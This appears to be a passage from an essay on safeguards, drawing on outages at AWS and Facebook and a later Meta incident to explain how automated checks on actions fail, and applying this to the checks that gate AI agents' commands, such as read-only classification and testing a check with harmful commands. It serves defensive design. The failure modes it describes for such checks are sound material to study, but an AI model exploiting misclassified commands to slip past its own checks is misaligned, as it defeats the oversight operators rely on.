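AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove. A hypothetical application receives 180 requests per second and runs in three locations that can each handle 100. If faulty tests remove one location, the other two can handle all the requests. If they remove two, 80 requests per second fail. A limit of one location prevents this, however wrong the tests are. But if two locations really fail, the load balancer will keep sending requests to one of them.

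Before admitting a user, AWS's customer support website consulted a system that stored account information. Its developers had designed the website to skip this check if that system failed. Instead, the system kept responding, but with invalid answers, and the website locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. A wrapper that depends on a risk assessor needs a rule for both missing and wrong answers. Missing answers are easy to detect, but wrong ones are much harder.

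### Facebook: a bug in the tool that audited commands

On October 4, 2021, all of Facebook's services went offline for about six hours. Engineers were doing routine maintenance on the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres. A command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity instead took down every connection in it (Facebook, 2021). Facebook had a tool that audited such commands to prevent mistakes, but a bug kept the tool from stopping this one.

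The account has only one sentence about the bug and does not explain what the tool examined or what it missed. The title of a later talk by an engineer at the company, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), identifies the action. Draining one router is ordinary maintenance because the others can carry its traffic, but if all of them are drained, the traffic has nowhere to go. A tool that judged each router separately could approve every drain, since each time it would find the other routers still working. This is one way an audit can fail, though it may not be what happened at Facebook.

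Engineers issued the command to assess capacity, which sounds like a read-only task, but it changed the network. This matters for AI agents because Claude Code's auto mode and Lin and Milani Fard's evaluator both let read-only commands run unchecked, so they must identify those commands correctly. It is safest to run these commands from an account that has no permission to change anything, so that a command wrongly labelled read-only fails.

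A broken check can go unnoticed while every command it receives is harmless. To find out whether the check works, an operator has to test it as they would a human reviewer, by submitting harmful commands in a test system. If the operator submits 299 such commands and the check stops them all, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of commands of that kind. The result does not cover kinds of command that the testers did not think of, and the operator has to repeat the test whenever the check changes.

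### A second automatic response, and a slow recovery

Facebook's DNS servers then made the outage complete. Each server was designed to stop advertising its location to the internet if it could not reach the data centres, on the assumption that its own connection was faulty. This is sensible when only one site has a problem, because users are sent to another. But because the backbone was down, every site stopped advertising at once, and users could not reach the servers even though they were still running.

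The loss of DNS also disabled many of the tools engineers would have used to investigate, and both the normal and the emergency network access were down. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed them further. An AI agent that reached the network through the same connections could not have undone the command either. An undo is therefore a reliable safeguard only if the action cannot cut off the access needed to perform it.

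Facebook promised stronger testing and more drills, including attempts to simulate the loss of the backbone, but its account does not describe a change to the audit tool. By 2024, the company, now called Meta, was combining automated tests, simulations and controlled rollouts for network changes, according to @Scale's *Safe Change Management in Meta Data Centers* (2024). A controlled rollout applies a change to a small part of the network first, which limits the damage even if every earlier check has missed a fault.

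*(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a later incident at Meta, caused by a faulty update to the program that starts and stops services in a data centre. The program wrongly shut down running services, including one it depended on, so engineers could not reverse the update in the usual way. But the update had reached only one data centre, so they moved users' traffic elsewhere, and most users noticed only a short interruption. The engineers then restarted the program with separate recovery tools that worked without it.
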